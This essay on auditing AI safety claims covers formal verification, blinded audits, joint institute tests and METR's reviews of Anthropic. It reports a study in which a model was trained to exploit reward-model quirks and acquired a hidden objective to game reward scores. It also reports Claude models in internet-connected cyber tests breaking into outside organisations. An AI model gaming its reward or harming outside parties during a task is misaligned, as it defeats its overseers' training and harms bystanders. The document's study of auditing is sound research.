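A language model is a mathematical function that takes a text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text, so someone could write a formal specification for its output. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) gives the example that every probability lies between 0 and 1. An auditor could not use a proof of that property to judge whether the model might help someone build a weapon. That risk depends on what people do with the text and what the model's actions do to other computers, and there is no accepted formal model of either.

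In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a world model that would describe how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification that would define which effects are unacceptable. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification in that world model. If the world model includes probabilities, the result could be an upper limit on the chance of harm, similar to the one Sydney Katz and colleagues calculated for aircraft collisions.

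In one version of the idea, the verifier checks each plan before the AI system carries it out and doesn't need to analyse the network that produced the plan. The Karlsruhe monitor works the same way, but its world model consists of two cars in one lane.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. He considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far too large for verification tools. He also argues that using a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone must then show that the world model matches reality. He would prefer analysts to spend their time asking directly what could go wrong and why. His main example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that machines for making DNA should require proof that each sequence is safe for humans. He thinks this would take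 a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of human genetic material does.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, similarly argues that proofs are about symbols, which for most serious threats only roughly represent the physical world. Even a perfect set of physical laws would not be enough, because predicting what happens in a city or a human body also takes detailed data about its present state, which nobody can collect. Dickson adds that a guarantee about a physical device holds only until someone alters it, so inspectors would have to keep checking it.

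Supporters of provable safety reply that they want engineers to design systems so that proofs are possible, rather than verify whatever system happens to exist. Engineers already do this with models of fluids and structures that leave out most of physics. Many supporters focus mainly on software, cryptographic protocols and computer hardware. A powerful but untrusted AI system could write the code together with a proof, and a small trusted program could check the proof.

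This is a good answer to the objections about size and labour, and it has become stronger since 2024 because AI systems have become much better at writing machine-checked proofs. It is weaker against the objection about the world model. A proof can establish that a program never drives two motors against each other, because the program and the motors' commands are known exactly. But to prove that an AI agent never triggers an unknown fault in somebody else's server, the verifier would need a description of that server, including the fault, and faster proof-writing doesn't produce one.

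Several teams could write world models independently, and the verifier could require a plan to be safe in all of them. By the one-direction rule, this is stricter than using any one of the models. It would probably help where the teams think of different dangers, but the check would still not cover events that every team leaves out. For an agent that can use the internet, there could be many such events.

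### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the closest thing to a test of independent audits without formal models. The researchers, many of them at Anthropic, gave a language model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it.

1. They trained the model on invented documents about quirks of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate.
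2. They then trained the model to exploit most of these quirks.
3. The model went on to exploit quirks that this training had left out. It had apparently learned a general aim, to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.
4. The four teams knew neither the aim nor the training method. They had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause.

Three of the four teams could inspect the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the training data, writing prompts designed to make the model reveal itself, and using tools that pick out concepts in the network's internal activity. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

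Access probably made the difference, but one team is very little evidence. Even if access had not mattered and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access. The exercise also had no harmless model for comparison, so it doesn't show how often such teams would report a hidden objective where none exists. The task may also have been easier than a real audit. A good enough search of the training data would find the invented documents, but a real model's unwanted aim may not come with a written description.

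This exercise is still closer to the missing trial than anything in formal verification. The teams were blinded and independent, they examined one frozen system, and the organisers knew the right answer. However, no team built a formal model, and the teams did not have equal access. The fourth team's result was closer to "unknown" than to "safe". An auditor who finds nothing after sending prompts for three days should report the result as "unknown" and state what kind of access they had.

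### Joint tests by national institutes

Government institutes have also tested the same models together. In November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom published a joint evaluation of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that they had tested before its release the previous month. Each ran its own tests of cyberattack skills:

| Institute | Test | New model | Best comparison model |
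|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| United Kingdom | Challenges at "apprentice" level, from a mixed set of public and private ones | 36% | 29% |

In the American test, the new model solved 13 of 40 challenges (32.5%) and the best existing model solved 14 (35%), so one more solved challenge would have produced a tie. In the British test, the new model was ahead. The results also differed because the institutes used different challenges. An auditor told only that the model was behind in one test and ahead in the other might have spent weeks looking for a cause.

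The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint exercises, starting with a pilot in November 2024. In the second, in February 2025, institutes tested two models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts, covering subjects such as privacy and violent crime. Safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. Both people and a language model judged the answers, but the model's reliability as a judge also varied by language, so part of the difference between two languages could come from the judging. The judge's definition of a harmful answer was part of the exercise's specification, and it could shift between languages without anyone rewriting it.

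The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents on tasks involving fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on what the tests revealed about the models. That seems sensible while the methods are so new, but it means these exercises can't establish how often competent institutes disagree about a model's safety.

### A reviewer who saw the developer's own evidence

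METR's reviews of Anthropic are a different kind of second opinion, because METR read the company's argument and nonpublic material instead of repeating the company's work.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR's criticism is of the argument, and the risk may well have been as low as Anthropic thought.

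The next disagreement was narrower. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives some of the numbers. Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it conceded that the true factor might be above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

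Even with an uncertainty of only 5% either way, a figure of 1.97 could be anywhere from 1.87 to 2.07. The two sides could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the figure exceeds a limit of 2. The ammonia teams were in a similar position with a house 1,000 metres from the plant. Seeing the range would have helped readers of "not yet by a factor of 2".

### What an auditor should ask for

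An auditor of a formal verdict needs enough information to find out what the verdict covers and to rerun the most important parts of the analysis. It makes sense to request most of the same information when auditing tests of a language model.

| Request | Control network | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Checksums of the network and the surrounding code | The same, plus standing instructions, tools and settings for generating text |
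| Assumption table | What the surroundings may do, the time step, the rounding and the exact requirement | What the test environment lets the model reach, who uses it, and what counts as a failure |
| Counterexamples | The starting state and every later step | Complete transcripts and the number of attempts |
| Validation record | The results of each check against the real system | Evidence that the tests resemble real use |
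| List of attempts | Every formal model the team tried, with its verdict | Every test the team ran, including those it dropped |

The assumption table has a precedent. In a 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to fill in a checklist confirming assumptions that METR expected to be "load-bearing" for Anthropic's argument about sabotage by AI. METR could not publish the answers. Even an unpublished table is useful to a second auditor, who can compare it line by line with their own.

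The requirement is harder to write down for a language model. In their safety frameworks, developers often set limits using words like "severe" without explaining how to measure them. Two auditors can then agree on what a model did but disagree on whether it exceeded the limit, so they should ask the developer to define the limit in measurable terms before the tests begin.

Replaying a counterexample also takes more care, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a hundred replays will all look harmless about 37% of the time, so failing to reproduce the misbehavior doesn't refute the original transcript. The auditor needs to know how many attempts it took to produce that transcript, and the second team should run at least several hundred replays of its own.

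The table should have a separate entry for test environments. In several cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told Claude models that their environment was simulated, but the tests were connected to the internet. This false assumption about the environment led to the four break-ins at outside organisations that Mascellino mentions.

### Reporting a disagreement that nobody has resolved

Sometimes the auditor can identify the disputed assumption but can't test it, for example when the auditor of the warehouse robot has the two opposite verdicts but no access to the robot. The most useful thing to report is then the condition under which the safety claim holds.

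The robot moves at 2 metres per second towards a person who may approach at 0.5. Let d be the delay in seconds before the brakes act and b the braking rate. The robot covers 2d metres before it brakes and 2² / (2b) = 2/b metres while braking. It stops after d + 2/b seconds, and in that time the person walks 0.5d + 1/b metres. The robot therefore stops within the available 2 metres if

```
2.5·d + 3/b ≤ 2
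```

If the brakes achieve 2 metres per second squared, as both teams assumed, the delay must be no longer than 0.2 seconds. Team A assumed 0.1 seconds and Team B assumed 0.3, so only Team A's figure was within the limit. If the brakes achieve only 1 metre per second squared, no delay is short enough. Anyone who later measures the delay (d) and the braking rate (b) can work out the verdict without either team's software.

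| Entry in the audit report | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Claim | A robot moving at 2 m/s never hits a person who steps out 2 m ahead |
| Verdicts | Team A: safe. Team B: unsafe |
| Kind of disagreement | Divergent: different delays and different assumptions about the person |
| Condition for "safe" | 2.5·d + 3/b ≤ 2 |
| Missing evidence | Brake delay and braking rate, on dry and wet floors |
| Until then | Limit the robot to 1.2 m/s |

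At 1.2 metres per second, the robot needs 1.83 metres even with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared. The operator can keep using it while someone arranges the tests.

Such neat conditions won't exist for language models, but the auditor can still name the disputed assumption, describe the test that would settle it and propose a precaution. Averaging the verdicts or siding with the majority would be a mistake in either case, because a single team with a counterexample may be right.

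If a counterexample can be reproduced on the real system, the auditor should report the system as unsafe under those conditions, whatever other teams have proved. If it can be reproduced only in one team's model, the system's safety remains unresolved. If the verdicts contradict each other, no one should base a decision on either until the teams find the error.

Neither the auditor nor the teams should decide what to do about an open verdict, because how much risk to accept and who should bear it are not technical questions. In aviation, a public authority makes such decisions. Under the White House accord, each company's board committee would oversee the response to an auditor's findings. Directors know their company well, but the company gains from releasing the product. For systems whose failure would harm outsiders, a public authority seems the better choice, and it should have the auditor's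 full report.

A "safe" verdict shouldn't determine who is liable for an accident, either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and endorses Amodei's view that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from liability. The same should apply to proofs, because if a favourable verdict gave developers immunity, they would have a strong reason to look for the formal model most likely to produce one.

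### Choosing the most favourable model

A developer can get a "safe" verdict for an unsafe system without any dishonesty by the analysts. It can commission several teams and publish the result it likes best. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of correlated errors, that a single team wrongly passes 10% of unsafe systems. With five independent teams, the chance that at least one of them passes a given unsafe system is

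```
1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41
```

If 200 of 1,000 systems are unsafe and every developer does this, about 82 unsafe systems get a favourable verdict, compared with 20 when each developer uses one team. The share of approved systems that are unsafe rises from 2.4% to 9.3%. The problem is worse when the teams' errors are independent, because teams that tend to make the same mistakes give the developer fewer chances to get a favourable verdict on an unsafe system.

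Choosing assumptions to get a favorable result is harder to detect, because every proof can be correct. A developer could ask one team to try a range of braking rates and then publish only the proof that uses the most generous one. The list of attempts is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the developer registers each verification with an outside body before seeing the result. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for the same reason.

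### Secrecy and cost

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

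That is a good minimum, but outsiders still can't repeat the assessment. Giving a second auditor access would help more than a longer public report, because the second auditor could disagree based on the same evidence. This auditor should come from another organisation, because METR has now assessed the same company several times and its staff are likely to bring the same habits to each review.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle with a small control network. A developer can keep the network's parameters private and still publish every assumption about the brakes and the road. If it hides the assumptions too, the public can't tell which conditions the safety claim covers.

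A second team also costs money, and the same illustration shows roughly when it is worth paying for. The first team passes 820 of the 1,000 systems, and 20 of those are unsafe. An independent second team that audits the 820 catches 18 of the 20, or one for every 46 audits. If the teams' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second team catches 9, or one for every 91 audits. A second audit is therefore worthwhile if the damage from letting one unsafe system through exceeds the cost of 46 to 91 audits. An unsafe aircraft would almost certainly do that much damage, but a robot that bumps into shelves may not.

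The calculation doesn't transfer to language models, because nobody knows the error rates. A cheaper first step is to pay a second team only to write its own assumption table. If the two tables differ on something that could matter, such as whether people may walk towards the robot, the auditor can order a full second model.

### When verification hides the argument

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, object to the growing faith in verifiable claims about AI. They examined cryptographic and statistical methods that let a developer demonstrate something about a system without giving outsiders full access. The designers of these methods make simplifying assumptions to turn governance questions into calculations, and they rarely examine those assumptions. Paris and colleagues argue that dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, and that the public trusts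 the process too much as a result.

A safety proof for a car's control network might assume that the driver ahead never brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared. Whether that assumption is acceptable depends partly on how cautious cars should be, which people dispute. Once the figure is in a model file, the dispute is no longer visible, and a certificate that the proof is correct can make the whole matter look settled.

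Disagreement between formal models is a reason to publish their assumptions, but it doesn't make the proofs worthless. Someone testing a self-driving car also makes assumptions when choosing which roads to drive on, and these are often harder to list than those in a formal model. The model's assumptions have to be written in ordinary language next to the verdict. People who work in a warehouse with robots can't check a proof, but they can read "the person stands still" and object that they often walk towards the robots.
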